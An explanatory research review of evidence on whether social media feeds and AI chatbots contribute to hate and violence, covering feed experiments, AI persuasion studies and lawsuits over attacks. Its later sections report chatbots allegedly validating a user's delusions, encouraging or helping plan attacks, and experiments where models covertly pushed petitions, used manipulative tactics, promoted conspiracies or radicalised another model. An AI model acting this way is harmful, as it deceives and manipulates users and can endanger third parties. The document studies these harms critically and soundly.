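Platforms can make posts less visible without deleting them by changing the order in which posts appear, and they can do this for some users and not others. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind on an Indian video and image platform with about 200 million users, which the paper calls TipTop. From February to December 2023, 2 million randomly chosen users received a random selection of posts in their language, while 6 million others kept the usual personalized feed. The users had accepted such tests in the terms of service but did not know they were in one.

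Kalra analysed 231,814 active Hindi-language users and counted posts as toxic if they scored above a threshold on Perspective. Most of the toxic political posts attacked Muslims. The table shows the average results for the first month.

| Outcome | Change under the random feed |
|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed | −27% (from 19 to about 14) |
| Toxic posts shared | −20% |
| All posts viewed | −14% |
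| Time on the platform | −35% (from about 7 hours) |

The averages combine a decrease in toxic posts seen by some users with an increase for others, because a random feed gives everyone roughly the average mix. The fifth of users who had previously seen the largest share of toxic posts saw 49% fewer of them, while the fifth who had seen the smallest share saw about 13 in the month instead of 10. Seeing more toxic posts did not lead users in the lowest fifth to share more of them.

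Sharing fell by less than viewing because users passed on a larger proportion of the toxic posts they did see. Someone who wants one hateful post a week to forward to friends, for example, can find it among 14 about as easily as among 19. Kalra concludes that people's tastes are largely fixed and that they seek out what they like. Searches accounted for a tiny fraction of the posts viewed or shared, so few users needed to search for what they wanted.

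In a telephone survey of more than 8,000 users after the experiment, political attitudes were the same in both groups, and Kalra could rule out differences as small as five percentage points. The experiment reduced hateful content on TipTop by a known amount, but its effect on how much the heaviest viewers of toxic posts saw overall is unclear, because they said they had moved some of their time to other apps.

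The random feed, like the release of a violent film, changed how people spent their time as well as what they watched. Even if Kalra had found less violence among these users, the reason could have been that they spent two and a half fewer hours a month on the platform.

### Hostile political posts on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a more precise change in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), work that *Science* published in 2025. They recruited American Democrats and Republicans who used X and asked them to install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they scrolled. A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party, distrust, and support for undemocratic practices or political violence. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight.

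In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed one of two parallel experiments, each taking part for ten days, with the feed unchanged for the first three. One experiment, with 727 participants, pushed hostile posts down the feed for a random group, who saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. The other, with 529 participants, added hostile posts that agreed with each user's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

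Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). After a week, those shown fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did, and those shown more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The margin of error around each estimate extends almost to zero. Oddly, removing nearly all hostile posts changed feelings by about as much as adding a few, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a real difference.

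Anger and sadness changed by four to five points on a similar scale when participants answered while scrolling, but there was no detectable effect on their reported emotions by the end of the study. Time on X and rates of sharing did not change significantly, so reduced use probably does not explain the change in warmth.

Kalra's survey showed no effect on attitudes, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the result from Piccardi and colleagues. They surveyed people the day after their experiment ended, while Kalra's telephone surveys began weeks later, and the shift they found might have been too small for Kalra to detect. The type of change to the feed may matter too. Piccardi and colleagues note that in experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election, showing posts in chronological order had no detectable effect on polarization. Reordering a feed by date may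 leave its most hostile posts in place.

### Leaving Facebook in Bosnia

In deactivation experiments, researchers pay a randomly chosen group to stop using a platform. Random selection avoids the problem that people choose their own media, which *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (2024) gives as a weakness of ordinary comparisons between users and non-users. Like an outage, deactivation removes the whole platform rather than particular content, but researchers can question the participants individually afterwards.

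*Testing the Effects of Facebook Usage in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Asimovic and colleagues, 2021) reports such an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The researchers chose a week in July when the country remembers the genocide of the 1990s, and hostile posts might be expected to do the most damage. By the end of the week, the people who left Facebook had a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than those who stayed.

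According to CSMaP's *New Study in Bosnia and Herzegovina Finds Deactivation of Facebook Accounts Linked*, an announcement from the New York University centre where the researchers worked, the effect was more common in ethnically homogeneous areas. In the announcement, Asimovic pointed to the role of offline influences. People who leave Facebook in these areas may spend the week talking mostly to members of their own ethnic group, whereas Facebook might have shown them posts by people from other groups.

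The result may not hold elsewhere. *Replicating the effects of Facebook deactivation in an ethnically polarized setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) repeated the experiment in Cyprus, another ethnically divided country. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, because the main effect did not reappear and the Cypriot data are compatible with no effect.

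Neither experiment measured violence. There is evidence on violence from Myanmar, but it concerns access to Facebook rather than its content. *Online speech and communal conflict* (2025) cites research suggesting that the arrival of Facebook increased violence only where ethnic tensions were already high, and reduced conflict overall. The increase where tensions were high matches the pattern for VK in Russia. The overall reduction is a reason not to assume that results from Germany apply to every divided society.

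### Newer studies of bans and rule changes

Jiménez Durán and colleagues described their study as the first on the offline effects of moderation policy. More recent work on bans has mostly examined what people write. In June 2020, Reddit closed thousands of hateful forums but did not ban their members. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, found that the most active members then commented more in other forums, where affected users' comments contained 20% fewer instances of hate speech. They saw no sign of people rebuilding the banned forums elsewhere on Reddit. Their data cover only Reddit, though, and people can look for the content they like on another app, as Kalra's users did.

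Companies that distribute apps can also press platforms to remove content. In 2022 Google began requiring apps in its Play Store to remove violent threats and misinformation more strictly. McRae (2025), in *Vertical Governance of Online Speech*, compared three alternative social networks that the rule affected to different degrees and concluded that the rule changed what people posted.

It can be hard to tell whether hateful content has risen or fallen across a whole platform. After Elon Musk bought Twitter and restored thousands of banned accounts, he said that hate speech had fallen, while outside researchers found that it had risen. Tech Policy Press' *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* suggests that both could be right. Musk was referring to how often people see hateful posts, but outsiders can count only how many are written. Researchers studying violence need to know how often people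 see these posts, and the platform holds that data.

### Clean assignment or violent outcomes

The experiments by Kalra and by Piccardi and colleagues measure the effects of changing a feed with few assumptions, because they assigned users at random. But they were too small to measure effects on violence. Suppose one user in 100,000 commits a hate-motivated attack each year. Researchers would have to repeat Piccardi's experiment on X about 4,000 times to expect a single attack during the week of altered feeds. Kalra's 231,814 users would commit about two attacks over the whole experiment.

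The 8 million people in the Indian experiment would together commit about 70 attacks. Even with a perfect link to police records, the random feed would have to cut attacks by roughly two thirds for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruitment makes the problem worse in the X study, because people planning an assault are unlikely to let academics monitor their browsing.

More participants would not fully solve the problem, because of how these experiments assign people. Kalra changed the feeds of 1% of users, scattered across the country, and chose a platform where people have few connections with one another. This prevents spillovers that would distort the comparison. But if five potential attackers know each other, probably no more than one of them would receive the new feed. An experiment like this could show no effect on violence even if the same change, applied to everyone,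 would prevent attacks by making coordination harder.

A law changes the feed for everyone at once, and the NetzDG study covered thousands of incidents. But its conclusions depend on assumptions about how attacks would have developed without the law. The law may also have frightened some people into silence or led platforms to adjust their algorithms, and the estimated effect on attacks includes any such changes as well as the removal of posts.

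A platform could combine some of the strengths of both approaches by reducing hateful posts in a randomly chosen half of Germany's municipalities and comparing police records between the two halves. At the average rate for 2016–2019, the country would have about 2,500 anti-refugee incidents in a year. Even under ideal conditions, that is only enough to detect a difference of about 11% or more, not the 7% suggested by the larger reading of the NetzDG estimate.

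## Experiments on AI persuasion, from opinions to actions

Researchers can assign people to a chatbot at random, as Kalra did with feeds in India, and can decide what the chatbot argues for. The early large experiments of this kind measured opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked 76,977 UK adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 language models.

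Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with an AI model. Models changed opinions most when their replies contained many factual claims. Instructing models to provide facts and evidence made them up to 27% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point to their effect. The techniques that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36–42% of the conversation's effect remained.

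### Real petitions and real money

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same kind of conversation leads people to do something that takes more effort than moving a slider on a survey. Its two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, recruited a total of 14,779 UK adults and randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects including nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs.

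About four fifths of the participants talked to a model instructed to get them to sign and not to reveal that aim. The rest discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling. Conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. To sign, participants then had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign. The researchers counted only people who finished every step, so they measured actual signing and not just the intention to sign.

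The table shows how much the persuasive conversations changed each outcome compared with the neutral ones.

| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Sent charity money to the petition's sponsor, not an alternative | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Share of own bonus donated to the sponsor | +4.9 points | not measured |
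| Clicks made to raise money for the sponsor (maximum 100) | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

The result for clicking, the most tedious of these tasks, is not statistically significant when a single petition about child poverty is excluded. The models were trying to get signatures, and any donations or clicks were a side effect, so these results don't establish that a conversation has less effect on more demanding acts.

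A chatbot can persuade people to donate money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional fundraisers in its last experiment. The 2,888 participants each received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked by text with Claude Opus 4.6, and others with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

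The effects faded. When the researchers gave the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they donated. In the study's experiments on political opinions, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

In their petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the versions of a conversation that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. If so, the many experiments on opinions would be a good guide to action. The first experiment had 15 versions, combining five models with three types of instruction, and the second had eight, each using a different persuasion strategy. For each version, they estimated the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in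 the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither was statistically significant.

These correlations are very uncertain because each version counts as one data point, giving only 15 in the first experiment and eight in the second. The 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79 respectively, so a fairly strong positive relationship is still possible. Random error in each version's estimated effects also pulls the correlation towards zero. The first experiment had only about 430 people per version, so chance could shift a version's signing rate by up to five percentage points in either direction.

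The evidence about factual information is stronger. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for letting the model combine all the other strategies. Versions that people said taught them more also changed attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments, but did not produce more signatures.

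All eight strategies, including the factual one, increased signing. The correlations compare versions of a conversation, so they cannot show whether the individuals who changed their minds were also the ones who signed. Some summaries of these results therefore go too far in saying that attitudes and behaviour are unrelated. The correlations do show that ranking chatbots by their effect on opinions is an unreliable way to find the ones that lead to the most action.

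Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mainly among those who had. Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes what people think, from mobilization, which gets people to act on what they already think. The comparison of supporters and non-supporters was exploratory, but a check suggested that starting near the top of the scale did not fully explain why supporters' attitudes stayed the same.

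### Other evidence on beliefs and behaviour

The effects on behaviour also vary with the subject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the United States and India. Participants either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, or read cards favouring one side. On public policy, the conversations changed more beliefs than the cards did and led more people to sign a petition, but did not lead more people to donate. In a financial task, the conversations led more people to invest a bonus, but did not lead more people to ask for professional advice. On health, they affected beliefs but neither of the two behaviours.

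The petition result is weaker evidence about behaviour than it first appears, because changes of opinion alone could have produced more signatures, without anyone becoming more willing to act on an opinion. Participants saw only a petition that agreed with their final opinion, and a signature counted only if the petition was on the side the model had argued for. Only participants who ended up on the model's side could therefore count as signers, including those who switched to it during the conversation.

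The DeepMind team also instructed some models to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, these tactics appeared in 30.3% of those models' replies, compared with 8.8% of replies from models given a goal but not told to manipulate. The increase usually made no significant difference to what participants believed or did, so frequent use of these tactics in a transcript is poor evidence that they worked.

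A false belief may also have little effect on what people tell others. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first of four experiments, a model without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Arguing against a theory made the mock social media posts that participants wrote considerably more accurate, but arguing for it changed them little. Behaviour can also change when attitudes do not, as seems to have happened after Germany's law on hateful posts.

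### When nobody has to talk about politics

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. This guarantees attention that a campaigner or propagandist could not count on. Some participants may also have signed or donated to please the researchers. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a wish to please is unlikely to explain effects that last for months. That is a reasonable defence of the results on opinions, but it doesn't apply to donations, because no effect on them lasted.

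Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied AI persuasion in conversations where people could talk about anything they liked. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants had already used the chatbot for four weeks when the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

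One group used a version of the chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Two other groups used an ordinary version. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The margin of error for the one-point effect includes zero.

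One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered an argument about basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered the subject, and the intent-to-treat effect of 0.034 standard deviations includes them. Assignment to hidden persuasion raised the share who encountered an argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who encountered one was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations.

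That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so low exposure cannot fully explain the difference. The hidden arguments had a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people with few openings, but they were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

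These results are reassuring about a company that quietly tries to change its users' politics, but less so about a man who talks to a chatbot every night about people he hates. He brings up the subject himself, so the chatbot does not have to wait for an opening. The experiment also tested arguments against users' existing views, whereas the chatbot might agree with him. Velez and colleagues did not study chatbots that agree with angry users, which matter more than chatbots that argue with calm ones if mobilization is the main danger.

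### From a signature to an attack

None of these experiments measured violence, but they give some reason for concern because a conversation of a few minutes changed people's actions as well as their opinions, and it affected signing mainly among people who already sympathised with the cause.

Most people with radical views never attack anyone, so even a small increase in the share who do would matter. At the rate given earlier, converting 10,000 people to radical views would add at most about 100 attackers. In a city where 50,000 people already held such views, raising the share who attack from 1% to 1.2% would add the same number without changing anyone's views. A survey of attitudes would detect the 10,000 converts but miss the increase in attackers among people who were already radical.

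The main objection is that signing a petition is very different from assaulting someone. The petitions came from respectable groups such as Save the Children and the Woodland Trust. Signing took about a minute, the opportunity appeared as soon as the conversation ended, and hardly anyone would disapprove. A supporter who hasn't signed may not have heard of the petition or got round to it. Someone who hates a group but has never attacked anyone usually has stronger reasons for holding back, including conscience, fear of injury and the prospect of prison. A technique that overcomes inertia may not weaken those reasons.

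The fading of the effects also matters, though less for some attacks than others. An attack that takes months to plan would probably need repeated encouragement, but someone who is already angry and has a target nearby could act before the effect of a single conversation wears off.

There is also no obvious way to convert an effect on petition signing into an effect on violence. Suppose 30% of people would sign a petition without talking to a chatbot, and 50% would sign after talking to one. Applying the same 20-point increase to violence would predict that a fifth of the population would become violent, which is absurd. Applying the same change in odds, an increase by a factor of about 2.3, would raise an attack rate of one in 100,000 to about 2.3 in 100,000. That would be a very serious increase, but nothing in the experiments supports using either scale. The petition experiments, like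 those on social media feeds, were also far too small to detect a change in violence.

A larger experiment cannot solve this problem, because no ethical trial could try to make people violent. Akbulut and colleagues state that inducing real harm in experiments on people is not defensible, so they used invented charities, funds and supplements. Unlike an injury, a false belief can be corrected before the experiment ends. After Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had raised participants' belief in a conspiracy theory, a second conversation corrected the false claims and left participants believing the theory less than they had at the start.

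### Lawful substitutes for measuring violence

The simplest substitute for measuring violence is to ask people whether they think political violence is acceptable. Costello, Rabb and colleagues did this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), a study run days after the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 1,042 participants who held conspiratorial views about the killing. Chatting with a chatbot that argued against those views reduced belief by about 7.5 points out of 100, compared with chatting about something else. Support for political violence did not change, averaging about 12 out of 100 in both groups.

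Support was already so low that the conversation could not reduce it much. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, another 2026 experiment with AI dialogues, the researchers expected the same problem with their measure of political intolerance. By recruiting people who start with high support for violence, researchers could learn whether a chatbot can make violence seem less acceptable to the people who matter most, though few of them would ever have acted on their views.

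Hostility towards a group is easier to measure because more people admit to it, but researchers have to measure it directly, since a message that changes someone's position on immigration may not change how they feel about people who disagree. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, reports two experiments in which AI messages shifted Americans' views on immigration and schools by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The effects on respect for political opponents were weaker and inconsistent.

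Researchers can lawfully try to reduce hostility. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) tested a five-minute conversation with a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the opposing party. The amount by which a friendly chatbot reduces animosity may not show how much a hostile one could increase it. In the conspiracy experiments, arguments for and against a theory had similar effects on belief but very different effects on what people wrote.

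Researchers could also measure small, lawful harms, for example by letting participants give up part of their bonus to take money from a stranger in a group they dislike. Or they could offer a series of increasingly demanding acts, from signing anonymously to spending a Saturday at a protest, and see how quickly a chatbot's effect shrinks. If it disappeared as soon as the act took an hour or risked a neighbour's disapproval, an effect on violence would look less likely. But taking a stranger's money with a researcher's permission is very different from assault, about as different as the noise blasts used in the laboratory studies of violent films.

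Researchers can avoid the ethical problem by testing persuasion on simulated people. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a small language model try to make another copy's beliefs more extreme. The second copy played 3,309 characters based on respondents to an American survey. These characters became more accepting of violent protest and more willing to go to war than characters in neutral conversations, especially when the first copy reinforced a belief they already considered important.

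This resembles the finding that chatbots mobilize existing supporters. However, the simulated characters also became more willing to go to war when the conversation was about a belief they considered unimportant, chosen from a list that included the claim that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. Few real people would go to war over such a belief. Simulations may suggest which conversations to study, but they measure how a language model answers when it plays a person, and no one has checked these answers against the behaviour of violent people.

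Researchers could measure violence itself in a trial designed to prevent it. They might recruit people already receiving counselling for violent behaviour, randomly assign half of them to be offered a chatbot that helps them calm down, and, with participants' consent, compare the two groups' arrests for assault over the following year. Because the participants would be at high risk, the trial could be much smaller than one in the general population. If 10% of the comparison group were arrested, a trial with about 3,200 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8%. The trial would show whether a chatbot built to prevent assaults can do so, and therefore whether conversations with a machine can affect violence at all, but not how often ordinary chatbots encourage it.

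## Violent incidents linked to AI, and what case counts can show

Researchers are not allowed to run experiments that encourage violence, but courts have begun to examine chatbot conversations that preceded real attacks. By December 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, faced lawsuits over a killing in Connecticut and mass shootings in Florida and British Columbia. No court had decided whether ChatGPT contributed to any of these attacks. Some plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's replies encouraged violence or confirmed a delusion, some that it gave an attacker practical help, and some that OpenAI knew of a danger and told nobody.

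### The Greenwich murder-suicide

Police say that in early August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. CBS News reports that the deaths were ruled a homicide and a suicide.

That December, Adams's estate filed the first lawsuit to link a chatbot to a homicide (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*). The estate's main claim is that ChatGPT validated Soelberg's delusion that his mother was spying on him. It also alleges that the chatbot's replies led him to see her as an enemy.

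Some of the chats are public because Soelberg posted hours of video of himself scrolling through them. The videos show ChatGPT telling him that he was not mentally ill and agreeing that people were conspiring against him. The public chats include no discussion of killing his mother or himself. According to the estate, OpenAI has declined to provide the full history, so outsiders can see only the chats he posted.

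His troubles also began before ChatGPT existed. Greenwich Free Press' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Intensified Old Greenwich Man’s Delusions* mentions that he was arrested in 2019 after a report of a man ramming his car into parked cars. The charges included violating a protective order. The estate itself describes him as already mentally unstable when he encountered the chatbot. This history makes it harder to judge what he would have done without ChatGPT's replies, but it doesn't rule out that they contributed, since an unstable person may be the one most affected by a reply that confirms his fears.

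In a separate federal case, Soelberg's own estate blames ChatGPT for his suicide. In April 2026, a judge refused to pause that case while the state case continued (Daily Journal, 2026). The ruling was procedural and did not address what caused either death.

### The Florida State University shooting

According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, a woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the planned attack and no legal duty to warn anyone.

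Florida's attorney general is also criminally investigating OpenAI over the shooting. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports an allegation that the accused gunman asked ChatGPT for advice, which is a claim about practical help.

Encouragement and practical help require different evidence. To show encouragement, a plaintiff needs evidence that a chatbot's replies created or strengthened an intention to attack. A chatbot may also give useful advice to a man who has already decided to attack, without persuading him of anything. The plaintiff then needs evidence about whether the attacker could have found the same advice as easily elsewhere, and whether the attack would have been less deadly without it.

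### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at the local school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account over conversations about gun violence, and the company had closed it. The main claim against OpenAI is that it failed to alert anyone. OpenAI has said that it considered telling the police but did not, according to The Associated Press (2026). She later opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the police.

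The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended calling the police, but that the public relations team overruled them. Bond quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, as saying it was "completely untrue" that public relations played a part in the decision.

Some plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT helped the attacker. In one suit described by Global News, the plaintiffs say it gave her "pseudo-psychological treatment" and information for planning a mass casualty event. In a complaint made public on 8 December 2026, the husband of an educational assistant killed at the school alleges that Van Rootselaar repeatedly asked ChatGPT for stories in which she carried out shootings, and that ChatGPT wrote them (The Canadian Press, *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter*, 2026).

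OpenAI gives a different account of the same conversations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarises OpenAI's motion of 7 December, in which the company accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT turned down the user's requests over 1,800 times and urged her to seek professional help over 500 times.

Both accounts could be accurate, because neither a count of refusals nor a set of violent stories shows what share of requests succeeded. A judge had ruled on 3 December that the complaints should be public with only narrow redactions, but the parties had yet to argue over whether to seal the complete logs.

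The claim that OpenAI failed to alert the police is also separate from any claim that ChatGPT made her more violent, because a company can miss a chance to stop an attack that its product did nothing to cause. Judging the effect of OpenAI's silence would require knowing what the police would have done with a warning. OpenAI argues in its motion that it had no legal duty to give one, and a court could rule on that argument without deciding what effect the conversations had.

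### Why cases cannot give a rate

The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of attacks, because one attack can lead to many suits. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new suits from people who had been at the school in Tumbler Ridge during a shooting that had already led to several suits. Other suits concern different events and combine several claims. In one, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, ChatGPT is alleged to have fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then written a plan for killing him.

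Counting each attack once would not produce a rate either. Calculating a rate requires the number of attackers who used chatbots and the total number of users, and the result means little without the same figures for similar people who did not use them. Lawsuits and news stories cover only some of those attackers. Police and reporters look through someone's chats because that person has hurt somebody, so they miss similar conversations that were not followed by violence, including any in which a chatbot talked the user out of an attack.

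Many attackers will have used a chatbot because many people do. Suppose half of a country's adults use chatbots, and 100 people would commit serious attacks in a year even if chatbots had no influence. If chatbot use is unrelated to violence, about 50 of those 100 attackers will be users. The table compares this with two cases in which chatbots have an effect.

| Effect of chatbots | Attackers who use them | Other attackers | Total |
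|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Raise each user's risk by 10% | 55 | 50 | 105 |
| Lead 5 users to attack and stop 8 others | 47 | 50 | 97 |

In the last row, chatbots reduce violence overall, even though five attacks would not have happened without them. Reporters could find the five disturbing chat histories and describe each one correctly, but they would have no way of finding the eight people who would have attacked if they had not used chatbots. Dahl and DellaVigna's study of violent films also raised the possibility that a medium could cause some violence while reducing the total.

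Even the exact share of attackers who used chatbots would not show whether chatbots cause violence. Suppose that 100 attackers were all young men, and that 70% of young men use chatbots. We should then expect about 70 of the attackers to be users even if chatbots had no effect. Compared with the 50% of all adults who use chatbots, that figure would look like strong evidence of harm. Rising use can mislead in a similar way. If the share of adults who use chatbots grows from 25% to 50%, the number of attackers with a chat history would double even if the amount of violence stayed the same.

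Studying only cases that ended in violence also makes warning signs look clearer than they were. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts a year for talk of gun violence, and the owners of 10 of them later attack someone. Anyone who reads those 10 histories afterwards will find alarming passages, but many of the other 9,990 may contain passages just as alarming. If the company reported every flagged account, the police would receive 1,000 reports for each future attacker. This doesn't show that OpenAI was right about Van Rootselaar's account, because its staff had reviewed the conversations and debated calling the police. Still, a judgement about the warning signs should take into account similar conversations that did not end in violence. A case-control study could do this by using company logs to compare attackers with similar people who did not attack.

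### What a log can establish in one case

A detailed log is still valuable evidence about a single attack because it records who first mentioned violence, what the user asked for, what the chatbot replied, and in what order. If Van Rootselaar repeatedly asked for violent stories, as the complaint alleges, then ChatGPT did not always introduce the subject. The stories could still have strengthened an intention she already had.

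The order of events can help show whether a chatbot gave an attacker an idea. If a man wrote his plan in a diary weeks before he first talked to the chatbot, the chatbot did not give him the idea. If a false belief first appears in a chatbot's reply and he later repeats it in a note explaining the attack, the reply is a likely source. In the Greenwich case, the full chat history might show whether Soelberg or ChatGPT first suggested that his mother was spying on him, and whether he ever mentioned hurting her.

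Chat logs are most informative about whether an AI gave an attacker practical help. Investigators can compare the advice in a reply with what the attacker did, and check his searches and purchases to see whether he already knew it. A claim of persuasion is harder to test because a log doesn't record intentions. The same violent story could be a fantasy, a rehearsal or an attempt to provoke a response from the software.

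One company's logs can also be incomplete. OpenAI says that after a series of cautious replies, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked the newer updates and would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If she did switch, she may have continued such conversations elsewhere, and another company may hold the ones closest to the attack. Even a complete set of logs would leave out her family, her health and whatever else was happening in her life.

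An investigator cannot tell from a chat log what would have happened without the chatbot. They may still reasonably conclude that it contributed, much as a detective may conclude that a friend egged someone on. But that is a judgement about one person, and it does not establish how often chatbots have the same effect on others.

### Collections of reports

Gathering more cases can reveal patterns that a single case cannot. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to a support group, the Human Line Project, between August 2025 and February 2026. Ninety-five came from the affected people and 90 from relatives, partners or others who knew them. Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account and recorded what it described.

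They found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 accounts. In 50 of those, the chatbot reportedly validated the person's beliefs, so the pattern alleged in Greenwich appears elsewhere. Only five accounts described harm to other people.

The count of five cases is itself uncertain. Two raters initially disagreed about whether to record harm to others in roughly 12 of the 185 accounts, more than the final count, and a third rater settled the disagreements. The first two had agreed on 93.5% of the accounts, but mostly because so few mentioned harming anyone. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was only 0.27 for this item.

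The 185 cases came from people who went looking for a place to report harm, so five out of 185 does not mean that 2.7% of users, or even of users with delusions, become dangerous. The figure could also be too low, because the form for friends and relatives listed outcomes such as arrest, divorce and job loss but had no option for hurting someone else. Morrin and colleagues treat their results as an early signal and explicitly make no claim about prevalence or causes.

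The results also depended on who was reporting. Friends and relatives described isolation in 84% of their accounts, and the affected people did so in 31% of theirs. Twenty first-hand accounts described a chatbot encouraging harm, but only one second-hand account did, perhaps because relatives had rarely seen the conversations.

Incident databases cover a wider range of cases by collecting news stories. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the raw counts in these databases depend on how readily people report harm, how many people use a system, and how often its use leads to harm. A rising count could reflect a change in any of these.

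The researchers tested their approach on American conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case was left in 2024 and three in 2025, so the apparent tenfold rise was mostly a rise in coverage.

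Mengesha and colleagues combined survey, traffic and company figures to fill gaps in the database. They estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose by two thirds, from about 2.4 million to 4 million. As a share of all such conversations, they fell from 60% to about 33%.

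This illustrates why exposure matters, but the improvement is not an independent finding. The falling share comes from OpenAI's figures on its own models' replies, which the researchers applied to every company's chatbots. They also counted bad replies as the harm, and nobody knows how many of those replies led to an injury.

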